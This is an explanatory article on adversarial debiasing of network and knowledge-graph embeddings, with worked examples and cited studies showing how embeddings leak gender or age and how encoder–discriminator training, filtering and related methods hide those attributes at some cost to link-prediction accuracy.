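# Adversarial debiasing of network embeddings: hiding protected attributes from learned representations of people in a graph

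## How can a network embedding reveal a person's gender or age?

A network embedding assigns a list of numbers to every person or item in a graph, so that a short calculation on two lists can estimate how likely the two are to be connected. Social networks use this to suggest friends, film services to predict ratings, and builders of fact databases to fill in missing facts. A small classifier can often use numbers learned from film ratings to tell men from women and older users from younger ones, although the ratings came with no such labels. The embedding picks up this information because of the way an algorithm learns the numbers. Adversarial debiasing tries to remove it by training the embedding alongside a second network that guesses the attribute, and adjusting the embedding until the guesses fail. Bose and Hamilton (2019) brought the technique to graphs in *Compositional Fairness Constraints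 for Graph Embeddings*.

### Learning positions from links

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a social network, the nodes are people and the links are friendships. In a film service, the nodes are users and films, and a link records that a user rated a film. A knowledge graph labels each link with a relation and stores it as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm). Wikidata, Freebase and DBpedia are large public knowledge graphs that each contain many triples about people.

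Link prediction means scoring pairs of nodes so that linked pairs score higher than unlinked ones. Recommending a film is link prediction between users and films, and completing a knowledge graph is link prediction on triples.

The simplest score function is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A user at (2, 1) and a film at (1, 3) score 2·1 + 1·3 = 5, while a film at (−1, 0) scores −2 with the same user, so the first film ranks higher in that user's recommendations. Training starts from random numbers. For each known link, the algorithm draws some random unlinked pairs, called negative samples, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the linked pair's score rises and the unlinked pairs' scores fall. Without negative samples, the easiest way to give every known link a high score would be to put all the nodes in the same place.

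Knowledge graphs need a score that takes the relation into account. The classic one is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013. It gives each relation a list of numbers too and treats it as a movement: start at the head, add the relation, and the result should land near the tail. The distance

$$d(h + r,\; t) = \lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

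should be small for a true triple and large for a false one. Suppose Einstein sits at (1, 2) and "born in" is the movement (3, −1). The sum is (4, 1). If Ulm sits at (4, 1.2), the distance is 0.2; if Munich sits at (4, 0.5), it is 0.5. For negative samples TransE corrupts a true triple by swapping its head or its tail for a random entity, and the training loss adds up

$$\big[\gamma + d(h + r,\; t) - d(h' + r,\; t')\big]_+$$

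over pairs of true and corrupted triples, where the bracket counts as zero when it is negative. With a margin γ of 1, the pair of Ulm and Munich contributes 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Ulm is already closer, but not by the full margin, so training keeps pulling Ulm in and pushing Munich away.

### Six people and seven friendships

Nothing in this procedure mentions gender. Gender enters through homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Song and Palanisamy (2026), in *Taipan*, who study how an outsider can infer private traits from shared graphs, describe it as a clustering of entities with similar sensitive attributes. ("Sensitive attribute" and "protected attribute" are two names for the same thing, a trait that the embedding should not reveal.)

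A graph of six people can illustrate how an embedding comes to reveal gender. Ana, Bea and Cleo are women and all friends with one another, as are three men, Dan, Eli and Finn. Cleo and Dan are also friends, which makes seven friendships among fifteen possible pairs. Each person has a single number, initially arbitrary, and a pair's score is the product of their two numbers. At each step, we update everyone's number by adding half of the sum of their friends' numbers minus the sum of their non-friends' numbers. This is the direction that most increases friends' scores relative to non-friends' scores, and with so few pairs we can use all of them instead of a sample. For example, Bea starts at −0.1, her friends' numbers sum to 0.5 and her non-friends' sum to 0, so her first update takes her to −0.1 + ½(0.5 − 0) = 0.15.

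| Person | Friends | Start | After one step | After two steps | Settled pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bea, Cleo | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.825 | 1.00 |
| Bea | Ana, Cleo | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.725 | 1.00 |
| Cleo | Ana, Bea, Dan | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.73 |
| Dan | Cleo, Eli, Finn | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.225 | −0.73 |
| Eli | Dan, Finn | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.800 | −1.00 |
| Finn | Dan, Eli | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.725 | −1.00 |

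After two steps, every woman has a positive number and every man a negative one. The raw numbers would keep growing, so the last column divides them by the largest. TransE prevents this growth by scaling every entity's vector to length 1. The result predicts links perfectly, because every pair of friends scores higher than every pair who aren't friends. Even Cleo and Dan's friendship scores −0.54, above the −0.73 of the highest-scoring pair who aren't friends. Someone who knew only that Ana is a woman and Finn is a man could also use the signs to label the other four people's gender correctly.

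The sign records which circle of friends a person belongs to, and in this example the circles match gender. If Bea and Eli traded places, the links and the six positions would stay the same, but the sign would give the right gender for only four people. With three people on each side, four is the lowest possible score for a guesser who may choose which sign means "woman". How much an embedding reveals about an attribute therefore depends on how closely the links follow that attribute. Links can also connect people to things, such as films they have rated. Two users who never meet but rate the same films in the same way end up with similar numbers, because the same films influence both users' positions.

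### Measures of prediction and of leakage

Studies of debiasing have to report both how well the embedding still predicts links and how well someone can still infer the protected attribute from it. They mostly use five measures to do this.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random true case scores above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | In the six-person graph all 56 comparisons of a friendship with a non-friendship come out right: AUC 1 |
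| RMSE (root mean square error) | Typical size of the error in a predicted rating; lower is better | Predicting 4 and 3 stars for films rated 5 and 3 gives √(½) ≈ 0.71 |
| Mean rank | Average place of the correct answer among all candidates; lower is better | Correct answers in places 1 and 9 give 5 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Average of one divided by that place; higher is better | Places 1 and 9 give (1 + 1/9)/2 ≈ 0.56 |
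| Majority baseline | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest value | If the largest age band holds 8 of 20 users, naming it every time scores 40% |

To calculate a mean rank, Bordes and colleagues replaced the head of each test triple with every entity in turn, sorted the results by distance and recorded the rank of the correct entity, then did the same for the tail. On a sample of Freebase with 14,951 entities, TransE had a mean rank of 243, or 125 after they removed competing triples that were also true. A few very poor ranks can greatly increase the mean rank but barely change the mean reciprocal rank. If the second answer in the table's example moves from rank 9 to rank 999, the mean rank rises from 5 to 500, while the mean reciprocal rank falls only from 0.56 to 0.50. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) interpret a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 as roughly second place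 on average, which is fair only when the ranks don't vary so widely.

The standard way to measure leakage is to train a probe, a new classifier that predicts the attribute from the frozen embedding. AUC also works here, as the chance that a random woman gets a higher "woman" score than a random man. Plain accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the majority group. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in knowledge graphs, cites a count in which 70% of the people in Wikidata are male, 20% are female, and most of the rest have no recorded gender. A probe that always answered "male" would be right for 70% of them without using the embedding.

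Bose and Hamilton trained an ordinary embedding on MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, without using the users' gender, age or occupation. Their probe recovered gender from the embedding with an AUC of 0.712. It did only slightly better than a majority baseline on age (0.412 against 0.367) and occupation (0.146 against 0.126).

In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) probed three recommenders of different design on the same ratings. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each group so that an uneven population gives the probe no advantage. The probes scored 0.70 to 0.75 on gender, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.57 to 0.62 on age in three bands, where guessing gives 0.33. On LFM-2B, a collection of music-listening records, they scored 0.62 to 0.68 on gender but only 0.33 to 0.34 on age, about what guessing gives.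 Leakage is common but not automatic, so it has to be measured for each attribute and data set.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The obvious remedy is to delete the attribute before training, but the MovieLens embedding was already trained without the gender column. Knowledge graphs allow a sharper test because gender is itself a relation in the graph. Given triples of the form (person, gender, female), TransE tries to position each woman so that adding the vector for "gender" to her embedding gives the vector for "female", which draws all the women together. Removing those triples removes this effect, so we can test whether the remaining relations still reveal gender.

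In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) tested this on DBpedia. They limited the graph to people in the United States, cleaned eleven relations by hand and kept about 200,000 triples. They trained TransH and TransD on these triples; both are refinements of TransE that let an entity have a different position for each relation. A classifier using the embeddings predicted gender with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.68, against a chance level they put at 0.5. They report that the embeddings still captured gender after they removed the gender relations from the graph. Predictions were more accurate for people with many links, as one would expect if the clues are spread across ordinary facts. They describe the work as in progress, and it covers one graph and one attribute. They went on to train a filtering network to reduce the gender information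 in the embeddings.

Occupation is the most likely source of this information. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) were the first to study how strongly such embeddings associate professions with one gender, religion, ethnicity or nationality. They tried the naive approach of comparing two people, Barack and Michelle Obama, by subtracting one's score for each profession from the other's. "Military commander" came out among the twenty most female professions, although Wikidata listed 1,077 men and no women under it, because one person's scores depend too much on the particular triples that describe that person.

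Their own measure changes one person slightly and keeps everything else fixed. Take a person's embedding, move it a small step in the direction that raises the score for "male" and lowers the score for "female", and see which professions become more likely for that person. Then average over every human in the graph. For TransE with a dot-product score the algebra is short. The step adds α(**e**_male − **e**_female) to the person's numbers, where α is the size of the step, so the score for profession *p* changes by

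$$\alpha\,(\mathbf{e}_{\text{male}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{female}}) \cdot \mathbf{e}_p .$$

The result depends only on how far the profession lies along the line from female to male, not on the person.

In Wikidata, the most male professions by this measure included baritone and military commander, but also banker (6,664 men, 280 women) and engineer (27,333 men, 1,124 women). The most female included nun and soprano, but also nurse and homekeeper. Results were similar in Freebase, with both TransE and ComplEx, an embedding method with a different score function. The scores correlate with the head-counts, but not perfectly. The share of men is higher among priests than among bankers, yet "banker" got the higher male score.

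Other comparisons also produced stereotypes. The value "Jewish" raised the scores of economist and entrepreneur relative to "African American", and "Islam" raised the score of terrorist relative to "Catholic". "Publisher" also came out as a Jewish profession, although Wikidata listed 16 Jewish and 18 African American publishers. Fisher and colleagues offer this as a finding that a simple count would miss. But a comparison of rates would have shown it, because the graph held 1,588 people labelled Jewish and 16,280 labelled African American, making publishers about nine times as common among the Jewish entries.

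Fisher and colleagues trained with the gender relation in place, so their result does not by itself show that gender can still be recovered after that relation is deleted. It does show how this could happen. Training pulls a person linked to "nurse" towards nurse's position, which lies on the female side in these graphs. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, point to given names and ZIP codes as other proxies, which someone listing relations to delete could easily overlook. Song and Palanisamy add that protected attributes also predict one another, so leaving one in the data helps to recover the rest. They also point out that, because of homophily, exposing one person's traits reveals something about that person's neighbours.

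Blocking questions about the attribute fails for the same reason. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, considers a service that refuses to answer "what is this user's gender?" but still answers "what might this user like?". An attacker who saw only a user's ten recommended films inferred gender correctly for 71% of users, both on Yahoo Movies and on a small MovieLens set. With five films, accuracy was 70% on Yahoo Movies and 63% on MovieLens. With randomly chosen films, it was 51 to 53%, so the information about gender came from the recommendations.

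*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports accuracies of up to 0.764 for gender, 0.465 for seven age bands and 0.214 for twenty-one occupations, using recommendation lists on MovieLens-1M. Roughly seven in ten users in that collection are men, so guessing "male" every time would already score about 0.7 for gender. The age and occupation results are stronger evidence that the attack works, because they exceed the majority baselines of 0.367 and 0.126 that Bose and Hamilton give for the same collection.

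### Fairness and privacy

People want the attribute removed for two reasons. One is fairness. Bose and Hamilton imagine a button that reads "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies." A user who presses it surely expects that the recommendations will no longer depend on gender in any way. The other reason is that the attribute can distort judgments of fact. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an automatic fact-checker relies on an embedding that associates politicians with men, so it is slower to accept a true statement that a particular woman is a politician.

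The other reason is privacy. Hayder describes a shop where some customers have agreed to share their age and gender and others have refused, but the purchases of those who refused may still reveal both. Beková and Alves note that companies also pass embeddings to outside service providers, partly because humans can't read the long lists of numbers. But Feng and colleagues guard against an attack in which an outsider has the user embeddings and the true attributes of some users, which is enough to train a classifier to predict the attributes of the others.

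A service can improve fairness without improving privacy. For example, if it knows every user's gender, it could use that knowledge to even out its recommendations between genders.

The usual formal statement of the fairness aim is demographic parity: predictions must be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For an attribute *s* with two values, Keidar and colleagues write this as

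$$P(\hat{y} = a \mid s = 1) = P(\hat{y} = a \mid s = 0) \quad \text{for every possible prediction } a,$$

and measure the distance from parity by adding up the absolute differences between the two sides. If a site shows an engineering job to 30% of men and 10% of women, the distance is |0.3 − 0.1| + |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.4. (Parity between pairs of people, which asks whether a model predicts links within a group as readily as links across groups, is a separate demand.) The definition takes no interest in whether the predictions are right. Keidar and colleagues give the example of a graph in which every photographer is Christian: an accurate predictor of professions would score badly on parity there, and a random one would score well.

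A recommender may make millions of predictions for each user, too many to check for parity one at a time. Bose and Hamilton therefore apply the condition to the embedding instead of the predictions. If a user affects the score only through the user's embedding **z**, and **z** is independent of the attribute, then every score computed from **z** is also independent of the attribute, so all of them satisfy demographic parity. Independence means that the mutual information between **z** and the attribute is zero, so knowing one does not help in guessing the other. This condition is stricter than parity on any single prediction. It also protects privacy as far as the embedding is concerned, because a probe could learn nothing about the attribute from **z**.

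## How does the adversarial game remove an attribute?

Mutual information is hard to calculate for an embedding because it depends on the full distribution of women's and men's numbers, and a data set contains only a sample of each. A classifier gives an indirect measure. If a very good classifier can't guess gender from the embedding, the embedding holds little information about gender. In adversarial debiasing, this classifier is called the discriminator, and it is trained against the encoder, which produces the embedding.

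### Two networks and their losses

The discriminator *D* takes a person's embedding **z** and returns a probability for each value of the attribute. Its loss for that person is the cross-entropy, −log *D*(**z**, *a*), where *D*(**z**, *a*) is the probability of the person's true value *a* and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when this probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

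The encoder keeps its ordinary link loss and adds a penalty that rises as the discriminator improves. For one attribute, the combined loss of Bose and Hamilton is

$$L = L_{\text{edge}} + \lambda \, \log D(\mathbf{z}_u, a_u).$$

Here *L*_edge is the loss for one link and its negative samples, *u* is the person at the end of the link, and λ is the removal weight. The logarithm is zero when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the true value and negative otherwise, so the encoder can reduce *L* by lowering that probability. The discriminator minimises −*L*, which amounts to minimising its own cross-entropy because the link loss doesn't depend on the discriminator.

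(The formula as printed in their paper adds up log *D* over all values of the attribute, including the false ones. With two values, that sum is largest when the discriminator always answers fifty-fifty, so a discriminator trained on it would learn nothing about gender. The theorem they go on to state requires the version with the true value alone.)

Their encoder has two parts. The first gives each person a list of numbers, and the second, a filter, is a small network that turns this list into a version meant to lack the attribute. The link score and the discriminator both use the filtered version. On the MovieLens ratings, one training round goes as follows:

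1. Draw a batch of ratings and compute the filtered embeddings of its users. Films have no gender, so the discriminator skips them.
2. Hold the encoder and filter fixed and adjust the discriminator to raise its probability for each user's true gender. Do this five times, on fresh batches.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the users' numbers, the films' numbers and the filter once, so that *L* falls.
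4. Return to the first step. After 200 passes through the ratings, freeze the embedding.

Bose and Hamilton report that the encoder did not get a useful enough signal with fewer than five discriminator updates. They set the removal weight to 1,000 unless they state otherwise.

In the six-person graph, Cleo's number is 0.9 after two steps of ordinary training. Suppose a discriminator computes the probability that someone is a woman as 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), which for Cleo is 0.86. Her links push her number up with a force of 2.85, the sum of her friends' numbers minus the sum of her non-friends' numbers. The penalty, with weight λ, pushes it down, towards the men, with a force of 2(1 − 0.86)λ, or about 0.28λ. The two forces roughly cancel when λ is 10, and the penalty is about a hundred times stronger than the links when λ is 1,000. Bose and Hamilton use Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps,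 so in their system a large weight affects the direction of each step much more than its length.

### Counterfeits and censored data

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the game in *Generative Adversarial Nets* to generate realistic images. A network called the generator turns random noise into images, while a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator learns to make the discriminator mistake its images for real ones. In debiasing, the encoder replaces the generator, and the attribute's two values replace "real" and "fake". Training the discriminator to perfection before every generator update would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternated a fixed number of discriminator steps with one generator step. In their experiments they used one discriminator step, which takes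 the least computation.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the adversarial game to hiding an attribute. Their loss is a weighted sum of three terms: the error in reconstructing the original record from its representation, the error in predicting some outcome, and the adversary's success at guessing the sensitive attribute. They used it to hide gender in census records while predicting income, and to hide race in hospital records while predicting readmission. They also erased surnames from pictures of faces without showing the network the same picture with and without the name. They trace the adversarial idea to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, which trained the parts of a representation to be unpredictable from one another. Bose and Hamilton compare their system with a graph version of Edwards and Storkey's method that trains a separate encoder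 and adversary for each attribute.

Edwards and Storkey warn that the encoder gets only a weak training signal if the discriminator is too good, and an uninformative one if it is too bad. They tried skipping the discriminator's update when its accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's update when the discriminator's accuracy was below 60%, and found that this sometimes helped.

As the calculation for Cleo shows, the problem arises because the penalty's push is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true value. This factor is only 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, but rises to 0.9 when *p* is 0.1 and the discriminator is badly wrong. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, calls it paradoxical that the encoder takes its largest steps when the discriminator provides the least reliable information about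 which direction would hide the attribute.

Knobbout scales the penalty by how much the discriminator improves on always guessing the majority. If the majority guess would be right 50% of the time and the discriminator is right 80% of the time, the discriminator makes 60% fewer errors (0.3/0.5), so the penalty is applied at 60% of its strength. When the discriminator is no better than the majority guess, the penalty is zero, which gives the discriminator time to improve. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, its updates slow down. After each round of training, Knobbout freezes the encoder and stacks a new one on top.

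Knobbout tested this on numerical representations of film reviews, hiding whether each review was positive. A newly trained neural network could recover this attribute with an accuracy of 0.81 from the original representations, 0.69 after the plain game and 0.53 after the modified one, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy also varied more after the plain game, with a spread of 0.12 over ten runs, compared with 0.03 after the modified one.

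### Why the best discriminator measures leakage

Consider everyone who has the same embedding **z**, and suppose that a share *p* of them are women. The discriminator has to give them all the same answer, a probability *q* of being a woman, so its average loss for this group is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The best discriminator reports the true proportions at each point, because setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to *q* to zero gives *q* = *p*. If 80% of the group are women, answering 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.500 and answering 0.5 gives 0.693. Answering 0.99 gives 0.929, because the loss penalizes its rare errors heavily. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this result for real and fake images, and *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proved it for attributes with any number of values.

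Substituting *q* = *p* turns the loss into the entropy of the group, a measure of how uncertain someone would still be about gender after seeing **z**. Averaged over the whole population, this is the conditional entropy *H*(*a* | **z**). So

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(\mathbf{z}, a)\big] = H(a \mid \mathbf{z}), \qquad I(\mathbf{z}; a) = H(a) - H(a \mid \mathbf{z}).$$

The second equation is the standard identity for mutual information, and *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) uses it to derive the adversarial loss in the same way. *H*(*a*) is the uncertainty about gender before seeing the embedding, which is 0.693 in a balanced population and 0.611 in one that is 70% male. The encoder can't change *H*(*a*), so any increase in the best discriminator's loss reduces the mutual information by the same amount. That loss can't exceed *H*(*a*), where the mutual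 information is zero.

In the six-person graph, the sign of a person's number determines their gender, so the best discriminator that sees only the sign has a loss of 0, and the leakage is the full 0.693. If Bea and Eli traded places, each sign would cover two people of one gender and one of the other, so the best loss would rise to 0.637 and the leakage would fall to 0.057.

Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, show that for a balanced two-valued attribute this leakage equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' embeddings, a measure of distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Geometrically, an encoder that succeeds in hiding gender makes the cloud of women's embeddings coincide with the cloud of men's.

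### What the guarantee assumes

According to Bose and Hamilton's theorem, the mutual information goes to zero as λ goes to infinity if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum before each encoder update. They adapted it from Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof, replacing real and fake with the attribute's two values. No actual training run meets all these conditions.

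"Enough capacity" means that the networks can represent any function. The original proof adjusts probability distributions directly, but training adjusts a network's weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore lacks a theoretical guarantee. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a later introduction to generative adversarial networks, states that the results depend on convexity and do not apply to deep networks.

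The assumption of an optimal discriminator matters more for privacy. A discriminator that falls short of the optimum has a loss above *H*(*a* | **z**), which makes the embedding look safer than it is. Suppose its loss on a balanced attribute is 0.68 when the best possible loss is 0.40. The leakage then appears to be 0.013 but is 0.293. The encoder is minimising a lower bound on the leakage, which can fall while the leakage itself stays the same. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes this point about adversarial training in general and concludes that the discriminator should stay close to its optimum. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* also suggests that over-training the discriminator might help. Five updates per round help keep the discriminator near its optimum, but they don't establish that a stronger classifier would fail, so studies train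 a fresh probe afterwards.

An infinite removal weight would make the link loss irrelevant. Whether this is harmful depends on the graph. Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In a "win-win" equilibrium, the attribute is unrelated to the main task, so the encoder can fully achieve both the task and the removal. In a "competing" equilibrium, the weight determines how much of each to give up.

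The six-person graph is a competing case, because the sign that reveals gender also predicts the friendships. The encoder can hide gender completely by putting Cleo and Dan at 2 and the other four at 1, so that each position holds equal numbers of women and men. The embedding still records that Cleo and Dan have more friends than the others, but its AUC for predicting links falls from 1 to 0.64. Hiding gender this way lowers the encoder's penalty by 0.693λ, so it lowers the total loss if the link loss rises by less than that.

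Putting all six people at 1 hides gender equally well, but every pair then has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. Edwards and Storkey, and also Bose and Hamilton, point out this trivial solution, a constant embedding. Only the link loss makes the first arrangement better than the constant one, and a very large λ makes the link loss negligible by comparison.

Image generators are less prone to this problem. Pittaluga and colleagues observe that a generator has to match a fixed collection of real images, while an encoder controls both of the distributions it is bringing together, so it can make them meet anywhere, including at a single point. Their own encoders often got stuck at a constant output. They prevented this by normalising the values inside the network and requiring each output number to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data.

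The theory doesn't show how to choose a finite weight. Knobbout argues that the trade-off between the two losses can't be predicted, that no particular weight guarantees any degree of hiding, and that the choice is hard to justify to the people who must approve a system. Knobbout would instead set a limit on how well a competent adversary can do, such as 60% accuracy at guessing gender, and preserve as much other information as possible within that limit.

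### Confident errors

The derivation uses the discriminator's loss to measure how uncertain the attribute remains given the embedding. This works only with the best possible discriminator. If the discriminator hasn't yet adjusted to the encoder's latest update, its loss can be high for a different reason. The table shows the case of a balanced attribute with two values, where the discriminator gives every person's true value the same probability.

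| Probability on the true value | Discriminator's loss | Entropy of its answer | Accuracy of its guesses | Accuracy if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 0% | 100% |

The encoder should stop at the middle row, where the discriminator does no better than chance. But the plain game rewards it for continuing to the last row, because a discriminator loss of 2.303 is better for the encoder than one of 0.693. There the discriminator is confidently wrong about everyone, so swapping "woman" and "man" in its answers recovers every person's gender. Pittaluga and colleagues identify this as one reason a classifier can recover so easily once the encoder is fixed, because confident errors still require a separation between the two groups.

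To strengthen weak pushes, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the generator to raise the probability of the wrong label instead of lowering that of the right one. The push is then proportional to *p*, so it is strong when the discriminator is right, but the target is still a confident error. Pittaluga and colleagues found both versions inadequate for hiding attributes of images.

The theory implies that the remedy is to retrain the discriminator. After a few more updates, the discriminator reverses its answers and its loss falls from 2.303 to 0.105, so the encoder has gained nothing. If the encoder then moves back the other way, the two can keep repeating this cycle. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) demonstrated this with a model whose encoder, discriminator and main-task predictor each have a single weight. With the predictor's weight at zero,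 the encoder and discriminator circled the solution without reaching it. A slightly different form of discriminator did converge, so the plain game does not always cycle.

The order of updates also matters. Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, hid the identity of 30 writers in images of their handwritten digits. When they updated all the networks at once, training tended to either hide very little or hide so much that few useful features survived. Alternating updates between the discriminator and the encoder produced results between these extremes. Xie and colleagues updated everything at once, citing earlier work that had found this easier.

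Other remedies change the encoder's objective. Roy and Boddeti train the encoder to make the discriminator's predicted probabilities as close as possible to uniform, which is the same as maximising the entropy in the third column of the table. Entropy is highest in the middle row, so going past that row would lower it. This objective also solves a problem with attributes that have three or more values. If the true value is the first of three, the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the discriminator the same loss, but the first still reveals something about the person. The new objective depends only on the discriminator's predictions, so training the encoder no longer requires anyone's true attribute.

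With the best possible discriminator, maximising its average loss would be the same as maximising the average entropy of its answers, because both equal *H*(*a* | **z**). The uniform target therefore helps only while the discriminator is not optimal, which in practice is most of the time. In Roy and Boddeti's test on photographs of 38 people's faces under five kinds of lighting, a fresh classifier guessed the lighting with 57% accuracy after the plain game and 40% after the game with the uniform target. Accuracy at recognising the person was 89% with both.

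Pittaluga and colleagues get a similar effect more simply for two-valued attributes. They update the encoder as if the opposite of the discriminator's current prediction were the true value. If the discriminator predicts "woman", the update moves its output towards "man", and once the output crosses 0.5, the direction reverses.

If 70% of users are men, a discriminator with no other information should give "man" a probability of 0.7, so a uniform answer isn't the right target for every population. Feutry and colleagues instead aim for the loss of a guesser who knows only how common each value is. If the discriminator's loss is higher than that, the encoder is trained to lower it. This also solves a numerical problem, because the plain penalty has no limit and can produce enormous updates.

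Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, refine the uniform target for attributes with many values, because a discriminator confused about dissimilar values may still tell similar ones apart. For each item, they split the values into the few most similar to it and the rest, and aim for a uniform answer within each group. They tested this on small photographs with 100 classes of object, hiding the exact class while keeping the broad category. The adversary's accuracy was 0.16, the same as they list for Roy and Boddeti's method, but accuracy on the category was 0.82 instead of 0.71. The test used images, where similarity between classes is easier to define than it would be for, say, occupations.

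### Filtering a finished embedding

Bose and Hamilton train the embedding, the filter and the discriminator together. Arduini and colleagues start from an embedding that already exists and train only a filter *F* and a discriminator, which they call a Filtering Adversarial Network. Since they no longer train on links, something else has to stop the filter from destroying useful information. They use a reconstruction loss, the squared distance between a person's embedding **h** before and after filtering:

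$$\mu \, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(\mathbf{h}) - \mathbf{h} \rVert^2 \; + \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(F(\mathbf{h}), a)\big].$$

The filter minimises this sum and the discriminator maximises it. Their paper writes μ as λ, which can be confusing because a larger value preserves more and hides less, the opposite of the removal weight. They tried values of 0.5 and 0.05. Dividing the loss by μ converts these to removal weights of 2 and 20, which aren't comparable with Bose and Hamilton's 1,000 because that weight is relative to a link loss.

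For the first ten passes, the two networks train separately, the filter to copy its input and the discriminator to predict gender. The adversarial game therefore begins with a filter that changes almost nothing and a discriminator that can already predict gender to some extent, which should reduce the risk of large steps in useless directions. After that, the filter takes one training step for every five the discriminator takes, the same ratio as in Bose and Hamilton's system. Both networks are small, with one hidden layer in the filter and two in the discriminator.

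Arduini and colleagues give two advantages over a link loss. Filtering requires only the embeddings and attribute labels of the people concerned, not the graph's triples. It also works the same way whatever algorithm produced the embedding. A constant output no longer achieves a low loss, because moving everyone to the same point gives a loss as large as the spread of the embeddings.

The reconstruction loss penalizes all shifts of the same length equally, even though some change the predicted links and others don't. In the earlier TransE example, Einstein is at (1, 2), and adding the movement for "born in" leads to (4, 1), which is 0.2 from Ulm and 0.5 from Munich. If the filter shifts Einstein by 0.3, the reconstruction loss is 0.09 whatever the direction. A shift up reduces the distance to Ulm to 0.1 and increases the distance to Munich to 0.8, so the prediction is still right. A shift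 down leaves Ulm 0.5 away and Munich only 0.2, so the embedding wrongly predicts that he was born in Munich.

A link loss would penalise the second move but not the first. Joint training can also adjust the embeddings of the cities and the relation to compensate for changes in those of the people, whereas a filter applied afterwards leaves the city and relation embeddings unchanged. However, joint training requires the owner to retrain the whole embedding with access to every link. The original embedding still exists after filtering, so filtering protects privacy only if the owner keeps the original secret and releases the filtered version.

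## How much link-prediction accuracy is lost?

Ordinary training puts gender into an embedding because gender helps to predict links, so hiding it usually makes the predictions worse. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) makes the stronger claim that user embeddings contain demographic information only because it helps prediction. The loss of accuracy depends on what else predicts the links.

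### Hiding gender in a graph of 2,000 people

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, any two people of the same gender are friends with probability 0.08, a woman and a man are friends with probability 0.02, and nothing else affects who is friends with whom. There are almost as many same-gender pairs as mixed pairs, so about 80% of the pairs who are friends are the same gender, compared with 48.4% of the pairs who aren't.

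The best an embedding can do here is record gender and score same-gender pairs above mixed ones. Its AUC is the probability that a random friendship scores higher than a random pair of non-friends, with ties counted as half. The friendship scores higher if it is a same-gender pair and the other pair is mixed, which has probability 0.80 × 0.516 = 0.413. The two pairs tie with probability 0.80 × 0.484 + 0.20 × 0.516 = 0.490. The AUC is therefore 0.413 + 0.490/2, or about 0.66.

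Now suppose the encoder hides gender completely, so that every position in the embedding holds equal numbers of women and men. Two people's positions then give no hint of whether their genders match. That was the only clue, so the AUC falls to 0.50. (A large embedding could still memorise the friendships it was trained on, but this wouldn't help with friendships held back for testing.)

The loss is smaller if links also depend on something other than gender. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are cyclists, and people tend to befriend others who share their habits. The probability of friendship is now 0.128 for pairs who match on both gender and cycling, 0.032 for pairs who match on only one, and 0.008 for pairs who match on neither. Averaged over cycling, the probabilities are still 0.08 within a gender and 0.02 between genders.

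| What the embedding records | AUC if only gender matters | AUC if gender and cycling matter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Everything relevant except gender | 0.50 | 0.66 |

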